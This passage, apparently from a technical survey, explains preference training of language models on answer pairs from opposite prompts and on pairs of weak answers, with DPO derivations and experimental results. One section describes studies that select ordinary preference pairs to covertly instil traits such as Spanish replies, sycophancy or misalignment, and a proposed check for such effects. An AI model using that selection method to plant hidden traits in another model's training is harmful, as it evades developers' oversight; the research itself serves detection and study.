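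Adjusting β can't solve this, because safe help never exceeds about 23% at any value with these two prompts. The designer has to change the prompts, for example by asking for "a harmless response that addresses what the person needs". In this example, dropping the positive prompt would also work. The negative prompt favours neither refusals nor safe help, so training on pairs in which the unprompted answer is preferred to the negative one leaves the ratio between them at 2 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it eliminates nearly all the harm. Real prompts may favour one or the other, but a designer can check by sampling answers under each prompt and counting the refusals.

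Yang and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem. When LLaMA-7B wrote the pairs, the trained model's refusals were so repetitive that only 66% of the three-word phrases in a sample of its answers to the harmlessness questions were distinct. The figure was 95% for the untrained model and 91% for the model trained on pairs from the larger LLaMA-30B.

### What cancels and what grows

Anything that both prompts change by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. If both begin with "As an AI" and this makes the model more formal, the formality doesn't affect the score. This is an advantage over context distillation, which copies every effect of the positive prompt, wanted or not. But errors also cancel. If the model gives the same wrong date equally often under both prompts, the date doesn't affect the score, so the score provides no signal to correct it.

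Any difference between the prompts stays in the ratio, whether or not the designer intended it. One of Liu and colleagues' positive prompts mentions "strict ethical guidelines and safety protocols", and its negative counterpart mentions neither. If such wording also makes the model sound like a compliance manual, training will strengthen that tone along with the ethics. Yang and colleagues' prompts, which can differ by a single word, reduce this risk.

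Liu and colleagues also use their grade during training. They subtract it inside the DPO loss, multiplied by a constant β₁ and limited to a fixed range, so that a pair that looks mislabelled has less influence. For pairs whose grade is within the range, the ideal exponent rises from 1/β to (1 + β₁)/β, so the method also amplifies every difference between the prompts a little further.

Some of these differences can't be seen in individual answers. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) scored every pair in an ordinary preference dataset by how much a particular system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) increased a model's preference for the chosen answer. This is the same log-ratio score as before, except that the unprompted model replaces the negatively prompted one. They then trained another model on the highest-scoring pairs. When the system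 prompt asked for replies in Spanish, the trained model replied in Spanish, although its training data contained no Spanish.

Their explanation treats a system prompt s as one list of numbers, φ(s), and a question p with its answer r as another, ψ(p, r). The log-probability of the answer is then roughly the inner product of the two lists, meaning the sum of the products of matching entries:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

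According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of the structure. In this picture, a system prompt pushes the model in a direction, and nearly every answer points very slightly along or against it. Thousands of answers that point slightly along it add up to a strong push, even if none of them mentions the behaviour in question.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same selection method to make models more sycophantic or misaligned. The effect was larger than after training on a random subset of the data, and it carried over to different models. As a possible check on such effects, the paper describes searching for a system prompt that gives the lowest DPO loss on the data. This should work because, under the ideal formula, the prompted model is the best solution when the rejected answers come from the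 unprompted model and β = 1. The search should therefore recover a prompt that describes what the data teach. A designer who wrote "be harmless" and recovered "be formal and refuse" would know that something had gone wrong.

In both studies, the researchers selected pairs to produce the effect, so an ordinary dataset should produce a much weaker one. Data from opposite prompts fall in between. Nobody selects these pairs for their side effects, but the same two prompts shape every pair, so the side effects are consistent.

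### How often the label is right

In the derivation so far, the label records which prompt produced which answer, and that record is always accurate. The label can still be wrong about quality, because a model sometimes writes a bad answer under a good prompt. Yang and colleagues compare the size of this problem with that of an AI judge's errors in a simplified setting. Every answer has a numerical true quality, and the qualities of answers to any one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one.

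The judge compares two answers to the same prompt and misreads the quality of each by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of one. It picks the worse answer only if its overall error favours that answer and is larger than the true difference. Each condition has a probability of one half, so a quarter of the judge's labels are wrong.

The two answers from opposite prompts come from two bell curves whose centres are a distance g apart. The labels become more accurate as g grows. They are 50% accurate when g is 0, match the judge's 75% when g is about 0.95, and reach 98% when g is 3.

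A large gap helps with hard pairs as well as easy ones. Yang and colleagues simulated pairs whose true qualities differed by at most 0.2. The judge labelled 52.8% of them correctly, because its errors were much larger than the differences in quality. Labelling them by prompt, with a gap of 3, was correct for 57.4%. If two answers differ in quality by d and the gap is g, the odds that the better one came from the positive prompt are e^(gd), or about 1.35 for d = 0.1 and g = 3. Labelling by prompt doesn't depend on reading the answers, and for very close pairs it is more accurate than the judge whenever the gap exceeds roughly 1.1.

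Opposite prompts also produce far fewer close pairs. In this setting, close pairs make up about 1% of the data at a gap of 3, compared with 11% when both answers come from the same prompt. If the gap is too large, a reward model can easily tell every pair apart and may learn little about fine distinctions. Yang and colleagues suggest milder prompts for larger models. Larger models' answers probably vary less in quality, so the same wording would produce a relatively larger gap.

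The real gap was much smaller than 3. Yang and colleagues checked their harmlessness labels against a separate reward model they had trained on human preferences. For pairs from LLaMA-7B, only 54% of the labels agreed with it, which corresponds to a gap of 0.14 in the bell-curve setting.

### Where the ideal formula breaks down

The bell curves also show how far the formula can be from reality. With these curves, the log-ratio score is g times an answer's quality, plus a constant. The ideal trained model's answers follow a bell curve as wide as the starting model's, but centred g/β higher. Suppose that g = 3 and the starting model's average quality is halfway between its averages under the two prompts. The positive prompt then raises average quality by 1.5, and training with β = 1 raises it by 3. If the positive prompt also makes answers h standard deviations longer than the negative prompt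 does, and length is unrelated to quality, then training increases average length by h/β standard deviations. A smaller β multiplies both changes by the same factor, so the increase in length stays in the same proportion to the gain in quality.

With β = 0.1, quality would rise by 30 standard deviations. Answers that good would never appear in the data and may not exist. The formula assumes full coverage, meaning the data include every possible answer often enough to establish its score. In practice, the model has to extrapolate scores for answers unlike those in its training data, and nothing ensures that going further in the same direction keeps making answers better.

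The formula also assumes unlimited data. With unlimited pairs for a question, a few would have the better answer marked as rejected, and these exceptions would keep the scores finite. A real dataset often has just one pair per question. Nothing in that pair shows that the label could have been reversed, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that the gap can tend to infinity however large β is. The outcome then depends heavily on when training stops.

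Finally, the model must be able to represent the ideal score. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a real network can express only some scores, because it has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are questions and answers, so training finds a compromise. Training can also make both answers in a pair less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further, and the lost probability goes to answers that neither prompt produced. Won and colleagues associate this with broad goals that many answers can satisfy, such as following instructions, though they describe their argument as qualitative.

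The percentages in the table are therefore not predictions. The formula more reliably shows which answers training favours over others, and that training can take a model beyond its own prompted version.

### Why random errors matter less than shared ones

Labels that are only 54% accurate can still be useful, depending on the kind of error. Suppose that 40,000 pairs are independent, and each has a 54% chance of pointing in the right direction. If the labels were coin flips, the share pointing that way would have a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. A share of 54% is 4 points, or 16 standard errors, above one half, so the data as a whole almost certainly point in the right direction. With 51% accuracy, the share would still be four standard errors above one half.

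Random errors weaken what the model learns. If the better kind of answer is labeled as better 54% of the time, the best-fitting score gap between the two kinds is log(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. With perfect labels, the gap would have no upper limit. A small β partly offsets this weakening, since at β = 0.1 a gap of 0.16 multiplies the odds of the better kind by about five. A model can therefore be much more consistent than the labels that trained it. This is one way it can do better than the designer, provided the designer's own labels are no better than these.

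This calculation covers one direction, such as harmless against harmful. A language model learns many things at once, and the same arithmetic applies to every regularity in the data. If the chosen answer is also the longer one in 60% of the pairs, the evidence for length is 40 standard errors from chance, and the training signal is stronger for length than for harmlessness. More data would strengthen the evidence for both.

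A consistent error behaves like the preference for length. Suppose a weak model usually names Sydney as the capital of Australia. With or without a prompt asking for a correct answer, it says Sydney 60% of the time, Canberra (the right answer) 38% and Melbourne 2%. When prompted for a wrong answer, it says Melbourne 60% of the time, Canberra 30% and Sydney 10%. Sydney is then six times as likely under the prompt for a correct answer as under the prompt for a wrong one, while Canberra is only 1.3 times as likely. With β = 1, training raises Sydney from 60% to 88% and cuts Canberra from 38% to 12%. Training on more pairs would only bring the model closer to these percentages.

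The AI judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have had a problem of this kind. Its harmlessness labels agreed with the reward model trained on human labels only 44% of the time. Random errors could lower agreement towards 50%, but not noticeably below it in a dataset of this size, so the two must have disagreed systematically. The judge's labels are not necessarily the wrong ones, because the people who labelled the reward model's data may have had different instructions.

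### Learning from the difference between two weak teachers

The same distinction between unrelated and shared errors appears in a theorem in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies whether a model can improve by learning from pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. It reports experiments in which the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, called the delta, was enough to improve language models. The theorem covers a much simpler learner, but it gives an exact condition for success.

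The learner is a logistic regression, which classifies an input as yes or no by which side of a plane it falls on. A direction in d-dimensional space determines the plane, and θ* is the perfect direction. For random inputs, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and θ*, and it falls by one percentage point for every 1.8 degrees. A model with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees from θ*, one with 70% is 54 degrees away, and one with 60% is 72 degrees away.

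Let the student have 80% accuracy, and let two teachers with 70% and 60% label each input. Training makes the 70% teacher's label more probable and the 60% teacher's label less probable. If they agree, the two adjustments cancel. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the 70% teacher is right in about 61% of those cases. Averaged over many inputs, the student moves in the direction

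v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the direction of the teacher that supplies the chosen labels, θ_r is the direction of the other teacher, and both have length one. The 70% teacher has more of the perfect direction in it than the 60% teacher does, so some of the difference points towards θ*, even though the student is already better than both.

The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between θ* and the student, the 70% teacher and the 60% teacher. Let e₀ be the part of the student's direction (also scaled to length one) that is perpendicular to θ*, which represents its errors, and let e_v be the perpendicular part of v. Then training for a suitable length of time improves the student if

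κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀⟨e₀, e_v⟩ > 0

and the number of dimensions is large enough. The term (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) is the useful signal. It grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. Here it is about 0.28 × 0.35, or 0.096. The term α₀⟨e₀, e_v⟩ is the spurious signal, which is positive when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors.

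Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the spurious term is usually tiny. Geng and colleagues calculate that in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers with these accuracies would improve the student.

The improvement may be very small, however. If all three sets of errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to only about 80.2%, and only if training stops at the right moment. If training continues indefinitely, the student's direction approaches that of v, which is mostly error, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, lower than either teacher's.

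The gain is much larger if the two teachers' errors are similar to each other but not to the student's, because most of the error then cancels in v. If the teachers' errors point in exactly the same direction, the best stopping point gives an accuracy of about 87%. This is encouraging for opposite prompts, since two answers from one model probably share many flaws. Two unrelated models would give a noisier contrast, even if their average quality differed by as much.

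With self-generated data, though, the student is the same model as the teachers, so the assumption that its errors are unrelated to theirs is doubtful. Suppose the 70% teacher's errors point in exactly the same direction as the student's, while the 60% teacher's errors are unrelated to both. The spurious term is then about 0.38, four times the useful signal, and the student gets worse from the first step. A correlation of only 0.25 between the student's errors and the 70% teacher's would cancel the useful signal. In both cases, the accuracy of the labels and the size of the delta between the teachers are the same as before.

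The Sydney example has this structure. The positive prompt barely changed the model's behaviour, so the chosen answers contained its usual mistake, and the negative prompt replaced that mistake with a different one. If the rejected answers had contained the usual mistake more often than the chosen ones, the spurious term would have been negative and training would have helped to correct the mistake. Whether an error grows or shrinks therefore depends on which prompt produces more of it. A designer can check this by counting the errors in each set of answers, but only for errors that someone can recognise.

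## Experiments with opposite prompts

In theory, training on pairs from opposite prompts can make a model outperform its own prompted version. Only a few experiments have tested the method, all on small models. Two of them compared the trained model directly with the prompted one, and the trained model did clearly better in one and slightly better in the other. In a more recent experiment, opposite prompts brought almost no improvement.

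### The first experiment

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method, tried it on three tasks. In the harmlessness task, the model responded to conversations that often contained offensive or unethical requests. In the helpfulness task, it responded to requests for information or advice. In the third task, it wrote a story outline from a short premise.

For the first two tasks, the two prompts differed only in a short description before the answer, such as "(giving a helpful response)" or "(giving an unhelpful response)". To increase the contrast, the researchers attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns. The outline prompts were less closely matched. One pair contrasted an outline "with some interesting twists and turns" with "a very generic outline". Another negative prompt had the model call the premise difficult and switch to a slightly different topic.

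LLaMA-7B wrote the pairs, and copies of it became the reward model and the final trained model. In a second version, the larger LLaMA-30B wrote the pairs for the same 7B model, so only the first version used strictly self-generated data.

For each comparison, human raters saw 200 pairs of answers in random order and said which was better, and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 8. The researchers converted the ratings so that the two models' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie. GPT-4 also picked the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs. The table compares the self-trained 7B model with the untrained LLaMA-7B and with a copy trained by context distillation to imitate the answers from the positive prompt.

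| Opponent and judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the harmlessness questions | Helpfulness questions | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, people | 5.44 | 5.30 | 6.52 | 6.02 |
| Untrained model, GPT-4 | 83% | 77% | 91% | 76% |
| Context distillation, people | 4.51 | 4.69 | 5.73 | 5.67 |
| Context distillation, GPT-4 | 70% | 68% | 90% | 72% |

The trained model beat the original LLaMA-7B on everything, but LLaMA-7B was easy to beat because it had only been trained to continue text, not to behave as an assistant.

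Context distillation is a stronger baseline. On harmlessness, human raters gave a score of 4.51, which is a tie, since the standard error with 200 ratings on this scale is at most about 0.25. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on opposite prompts in 70% of cases, but it agreed with the human raters on only 71% of the individual answers in this comparison. On helpfulness and story outlines, both people and GPT-4 clearly preferred the model trained on opposite prompts.

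Yang and colleagues did not include the prompted model itself among the opponents. A distilled model can be slightly worse than the prompted model it imitates, as happened in the 2021 experiment with fourteen sample conversations, so beating a distilled model is only indirect evidence that training went beyond the prompt.

### Better answers from unreliable labels

The reward model behind these results was surprisingly poor at predicting what people prefer. Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. It matched the human labels on 64.4% of the helpfulness pairs but only 52.4% of the harmlessness pairs, which is about two standard errors above chance.

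Averaging out random errors over many pairs can't fully explain how this reward model produced a better chatbot, because its 52.4% accuracy was measured after training, when that averaging had already happened. A more likely explanation is that the reward model was much better at recognising the worst answers than at ranking ordinary ones. Suppose that both answers are acceptable in 94% of the test pairs, and the reward model is right half the time. In the other 6%, one answer is openly abusive, and the reward model is right 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 52.4%, but reinforcement learning will still teach the chatbot not to be abusive.

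The chatbot also needs only one kind of answer that reliably gets a high score from the reward model, and a polite refusal suits almost any hostile conversation. The 7B model's repetitive refusals fit this explanation, although the researchers did not test it. They point out that the human labels may also contain errors or biases.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that agreement with human labels poorly predicts how well training will work. When LLaMA-7B labeled pairs of answers to a single prompt, the reward model trained on those labels matched human labels on only 35.6% of harmlessness pairs, far below chance. The chatbot trained with that reward model still scored 1.11 for harmlessness, compared with 0.26 for the untrained model and 1.43 for the model trained on opposite prompts. These scores come from a separate reward model that Yang and colleagues trained on human preferences.

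More accurate labels did not help either. When LLaMA-30B wrote the pairs instead of LLaMA-7B, the share of correct labels, as measured by the same separate reward model, rose from 54% to 60% for harmlessness and from 68% to 74% for helpfulness. But the chatbot trained on the larger model's pairs scored slightly lower on both harmlessness (1.28 instead of 1.43) and helpfulness (0.80 instead of 0.98). Human raters also gave it a much smaller lead over the untrained model on story outlines (5.03 instead of 6.02). So the gains from strictly self-generated data did not depend on a stronger model's help.

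### Which parts of the method matter

Yang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the answers from the opposite prompts but replaced the labels with the model's own judgment of each pair. When LLaMA-7B was the judge, GPT-4 preferred the original method in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness, 86% on helpfulness and 89% on outlines. The small model could write a good answer and a bad one on request, but could not reliably identify the better one afterwards.

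With LLaMA-30B, labelling by prompt and labelling by judge worked about equally well for harmlessness and helpfulness, where labelling by prompt won 55% and 47% of comparisons. The judge's labels were better for outlines, where labelling by prompt won only 36%. The advantage of labelling by prompt therefore seems to arise because small models are weak judges. Current models are far better judges than LLaMA-30B, so they may benefit less from it.

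In another variation, the model wrote both answers under the positive prompt and then judged them. GPT-4 preferred the original method in 81% of comparisons on harmlessness, 90% on helpfulness and 81% on outlines. These rates were about as high as when both answers came from a neutral prompt, so better wording alone did not help the judged version. Yang and colleagues conclude that the contrast between the prompts is what matters. However, this variation removed the contrast and also used the weak 7B judge for labelling, so either change could explain the result.

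In a later experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one model on answers to opposite prompts and another on answers to a single prompt. They used their grade for both, since it relies on each answer's probabilities under the two opposite prompts and can be applied whichever way the answers were produced. When GPT-4 compared the models on a set of safety questions, the one trained on opposite-prompt answers won 53% of the comparisons, lost 24% and tied the rest. Because both models used the grade, this is stronger evidence that the contrast between prompts itself helps.

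### Longer answers

The trained models often wrote more than their opponents, and both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. On the helpfulness questions, Yang and colleagues' 7B model used 118 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, compared with 79 for the untrained model and 34 for the distilled one. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the distilled model replied "The light bulb." The model trained on opposite prompts wrote a long, much more informative paragraph, but wrongly credited Edison with inventing the video camera.

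Length can't explain all the gains over the untrained model. On the harmlessness questions, both models' answers averaged about 67 tokens, and people still preferred the trained model's. Its outlines were shorter than the untrained model's, at 116 tokens against 159, although many of the untrained model's were long only because it failed to stop. Length is a more serious problem in the comparison with context distillation, because the trained model's clear wins were on helpfulness, where its answers were more than three times as long, and on outlines, which were 44% longer.

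On harmlessness, the answers were two and a half times as long as the distilled model's, but the extra length did not impress the human raters. Greater length is partly a real improvement, since a one-line answer is often unhelpful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write more because longer answers fit the criteria better. Adjusting for length would show how much of the preference remains.

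### A direct comparison with the prompted model

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether training can beat prompting. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions. The models wrote pairs under the same opposite prompts as in the earlier experiment. Liu and colleagues then trained with DPO, including the grade in the loss.

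GPT-4 compared the trained 7B model with the untrained 7B model under the positive prompt. On the safety questions, the trained model won 47% of comparisons, lost 18% and tied 35%. Excluding ties, it won 72%. The paper describes the margin in one sentence as just over 9 points, but its reported figures give 29. The trained model's advantage fits the ideal formula, which raises the ratio between the two prompts' probabilities to the 12th power with the settings used here (β = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.2).

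The judge was told to consider harmlessness first, but also helpfulness and "level of detail", so longer answers may again have had an advantage. The comparison covers one model and one set of questions. The trained model was also trained with the grade, and the researchers did not compare a model trained on plain opposite prompts with the prompted model. When they compared the two training methods with each other, the version with the grade won 30% to 17%, with 53% ties.

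A public reward model scored the models' answers for harm, with lower scores meaning less harm. On the safety questions, the untrained 7B model scored 6.28, compared with 3.58 after context distillation, 3.32 with Yang and colleagues' method, and 1.92 with Liu and colleagues' method. Context distillation, which trains the model to imitate the positive prompt's answers, therefore achieved 62% of the total improvement. It achieved 85% on a second set of questions, and 84% and 87% for the 13B model. Training on the contrast reduced harm further, but by less than imitation had.

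The method also worked on two other models. On the safety questions, Mistral-7B beat its untrained version by 58% to 19%, and Falcon-7B beat its untrained version by 54% to 18%.

Liu and colleagues had people choose the better answer in each of 1,000 self-generated pairs. The 7B model's grade matched their choice in 79% of cases. When the researchers prompted the same model to state which answer was better, its choice matched theirs in only 57% of cases, and even the 70B version reached only 66%. A small model's probabilities can thus contain information about quality that is missing from its stated judgments.

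This ability disappeared on answers from other sources, where the 7B model's grade agreed with people 51% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that these answers differ in many other ways, which obscure the difference in harmlessness that the prompts are meant to detect. Part of the success on self-generated pairs comes from the fact that the grade can often reveal which prompt produced which answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the grade also tracked GPT-4's preferences when both answers came from the same prompt.

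### Asking for an answer of a stated score

In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced "good" and "bad" with numerical scores. Their positive prompt asks for "a top-notch response that merits a perfect score of 10 out of 10". The other prompt asks for a good response that merits a lower score, such as 3. The designer can adjust the difference between the answers by changing one number.

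The researchers had first tried using Mistral-7B as a judge, but it gave more than 80% of its own answers a score of 4 out of 5, so it was hard to form useful pairs. The model was better at writing answers to match a requested score. When the researchers requested higher scores, a separate reward model rated the answers higher. This check is important because their mathematical argument that the pairs differ in quality assumes the model already associates each score with the right level of quality.

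Training ran for three rounds, and the model from each round wrote the pairs for the next. The requested score for the rejected answer rose from 3 to 5 and then to 7 (9 in one passage of the paper), so the two answers in each pair became harder to tell apart. The starting model had already learned from a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, so only the improvement after that point comes from self-generated pairs.

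The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. It gives a raw win rate and a length-adjusted win rate. MT-Bench, a smaller test of multi-turn conversations, is scored out of 10.

| Mistral-7B | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no prompt | 21.5% | 20.1% | 6.0 |
| Starting model, positive prompt | 22.5% | 21.9% | 5.5 |
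| After one round | 23.4% | 21.6% | 5.8 |
| After three rounds | 25.9% | 24.9% | 6.0 |

After one round, the trained model and the prompted one differed by about a point on AlpacaEval, which could easily be chance with 805 requests. After three rounds, the trained model was 3.4 points ahead. On MT-Bench, its final score was the same as the starting model's.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the prompted model, which often opened with remarks such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer" that lowered its scores. Xu and colleagues filtered answers with such remarks out of the training data, but the remarks remained in the prompted model's test answers. Some of the trained model's lead may therefore come from this filtering, and a designer could remove the remarks from the prompted model's output without any training.

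The narrowing gap seems to have mattered. When the researchers kept the rejected score at 3 in every round, the length-adjusted win rate barely changed, from 23.4% after the first round to 23.7% after the third. Once the model can easily tell the two answers apart, it learns little from more pairs of the same kind. A second model, Mistral-Instruct-7B, improved from 30.4% to 34.5% over three rounds of the full method. Its raw win rate rose almost twice as much, from 34.2% to 42.0%, which suggests that its answers also became longer.

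### A failure on newer models

There appear to be few tests of opposite prompts on more recent models. The closest is *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, both released in 2024 and far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026. *RLCSD* (2026) uses a related contrast between correct and incorrect hints to train reasoning, but it doesn't test prompts that ask for good and bad behaviour.

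The researchers first trained both models on ordinary conversations. Then they generated preference pairs with opposite system prompts and trained the models on them with DPO. This barely changed the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which went from 5.6% to 5.9% for the Llama model and from 10.0% to 9.8% for the Qwen model.

The researchers had much more success when they used the same kind of opposite prompts indirectly. They ran each model on 1,024 instructions under a positive and a negative prompt and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute. The typical difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction for each layer. The model then wrote answers without either prompt, while the researchers added a small amount of this direction to its activations for the chosen answer and subtracted a smaller amount for the rejected one. After training on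 these pairs, Llama had a win rate of 16.1% and Qwen had one of 17.2%.

Chen and colleagues think direct prompting failed because the pairs differed in superficial ways. A "helpful" prompt may add phrases like "I'm happy to help!", and the model can learn those instead of learning to help. As evidence, they report how often the model ranked the two answers correctly during training. With opposite prompts, accuracy reached 97–98% after 100 training steps and 99% after 150, about a fifth of the way through the data. With the activation method, it was still about 85% after 600 steps.

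These figures show that the prompted pairs were very easy to tell apart, but not which cue the model used. A huge difference in real quality would produce the same pattern. The paper's general prompts are extreme. The positive one asks for a "good, respectful and honest assistant", and the negative one describes a "bad, disrespectful and dishonest" assistant that shares false information when necessary. A model that can already hold a normal conversation can probably distinguish these without learning anything about what makes a good answer better.

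The activation method produced small but consistent differences. An outside reward model scored the positive answer higher in 93.5% of pairs, although the average scores were close, at 17.6 and 17.2. It is hard to get both accurate labels and similar answers from prompts. But the researchers also used that reward model to choose how strongly to push in each direction, so an external signal influenced the successful version.

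The comparison with Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their negative prompt still asked for a good answer, but one with a lower score, and training steadily improved results on the same benchmark. However, the two studies started from different models, and neither tested both mild and hostile negative prompts on the same model. Anyone using opposite prompts on a capable model would do well to start with a mild contrast and check how quickly the model learns to tell the answers apart.

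### The designer's own answers

None of these researchers answered the test questions themselves, so the experiments can't show whether a model gives better answers than the person who wrote its prompts. The human raters in Yang and colleagues' experiment only compared one model's answers with another's. Their instructions were to go with their initial reaction and not spend a lot of time on any answer.

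Quick ratings like these can miss factual errors. One test question asked for directions to the Gershwin Theatre in New York, which is at 222 West 51st Street. The 7B model trained on opposite prompts directed the user to 47th Street and then put the entrance at 50th Street. A designer who looked up the address would have given a better answer, so a model can win most of its comparisons with other small models and still do worse than its designer on some questions.

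The measurements of label accuracy have a different limitation. Yang and colleagues report 64.4% agreement with human labels, and Liu and colleagues report 79%, but both treat the human labels as correct. A model more accurate than the labellers would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them, so these figures can't show that a model has surpassed its designer's labels.

One result bears on whether training can produce good behaviour that the prompts don't mention. Three of the sixteen phrase pairs for harmlessness also mentioned helpfulness, so the designers had partly requested the gain in helpfulness on those questions. In a separate run, Yang and colleagues used four pairs that mentioned only harm, toxicity, ethics and offence. GPT-4 judged the trained model less harmful than the untrained one in 81% of comparisons, but the trained model's answers often had nothing to do with the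 conversation. The designers also wanted relevant answers, but training didn't encourage them once the prompts no longer mentioned helpfulness.

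## Experiments with pairs in which both answers are weak

A model can exceed its own training data only if training takes it beyond the better answer in each pair. Geng and colleagues proved a theorem about two weak teachers that covers a simplified version of this problem, and they also tested whether this happens in real language models. They built pairs in which the chosen answer was generally no better than what the model could already write, and most of the models still improved. The developers of a leading open model soon adopted the method. In later experiments, the method also passed on unwanted differences between the two sources of answers, and the gains often disappeared with other models.

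### Two conditions

The delta learning hypothesis is that the difference between two weak answers is enough for a model to learn from. Pairs that support it have to meet two conditions. First, the chosen answers must be no better than the model's current ability, so that imitating them doesn't help the model or makes it worse. Otherwise, an improvement could be ordinary learning from good examples. Second, preference training on the same pairs must make the model better than the chosen answers.

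In a pilot study, Geng and colleagues took a public dataset of ranked answers from many models and removed every answer from a model rated close to Llama 3.2 3B or above it. Training Llama to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. Training it on the pairs with DPO raised the score to 59.0. However, the answers had been ranked by GPT-4, a much stronger model.

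### Three headings over two

One of these experiments is very close to the method of opposite prompts. It defined an answer's quality as just the number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote all the answers itself, from prompts that differed only in how many headings they asked for, and a script checked the count. The training questions asked for bold headings without giving a number.

| Training | Headings per answer |
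|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Preferring 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with 3 headings over another | 6.1 |

Both conditions hold. Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, while training it to prefer three headings over two multiplied the number by almost fourteen. Reversed pairs had the opposite effect and equal pairs had almost none, so the result depended on the direction of the difference. If the designer's goal were as many headings as possible, the trained model would far surpass both its data and the prompts that produced the data.

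A designer who prefers three headings to two probably wants a little more structure, not 81 headings, but nothing in the pairs shows where to stop. The ideal formula for opposite prompts doesn't set a limit either. An answer with 81 headings never occurs under either prompt, so the ratio that determines its score is zero divided by zero. The network had to extrapolate, and it added far too much formatting. In an example from the paper, the trained model answers a question about graph theory by putting nearly every word in bold.

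The result also conflicts with a theorem from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) that DPO does not change the probability of a good answer with no chance of appearing in the data. The theorem can hold only if the probability of each answer can change separately. In a real network, the same parameters affect all answers, so learning to prefer three headings to two also affects answers with 81 headings.

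Pan and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a trained model to write answers much better than the chosen ones. They derive the same ideal formula as for opposite prompts, but for any two sources of answers. The formula supports their view only in the special case where training reproduces the source of the chosen answers.

### A model's own answers against a smaller model's

General quality is harder to measure than headings. To test it, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 questions, marked its answers as chosen, and paired them with rejected answers from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Because Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen answers itself, they could not be better than what it could already produce.

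The model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Imitating its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The hypothesis predicts the direction of these differences, but a gain of 0.4 points is tiny. One test of instruction following accounts for half of it, and the score on a set of reasoning problems fell by 1.3 points. Geng and colleagues give no error bars, so chance could account for much of the gain.

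Their theorem suggests that when the chosen answers are the student's own, training on such a contrast should help only if the weaker model makes the same kinds of errors as the student, and makes more of them. For a student with 80% accuracy and a weaker model with 70%, the theorem requires a correlation of more than about 0.53 between their errors. Two models from the same family may well meet this requirement, but a negative prompt may not, because it can replace the model's usual mistakes with different ones, as in the example of Australia's capital.

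### A cheap recipe against the Tülu 3 data

The largest test used Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a pre-trained model into a chatbot. Its preference data cover about 271,000 prompts. Many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced all the answers. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. They used no judge, and generating the answers took about 6% as much computation as generating the originals.

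| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | several models | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks. The lead of 0.4 points over the Tülu 3 data is best read as a tie, especially because Geng and colleagues reported the best of several runs with different random seeds, a practice they took from Tülu 3's developers. A tie is still remarkable, because GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data 4.44 out of 5 on average and those from Qwen 3B only 3.98. The recipe also matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo 2 7B, with 55.0 against 54.8.

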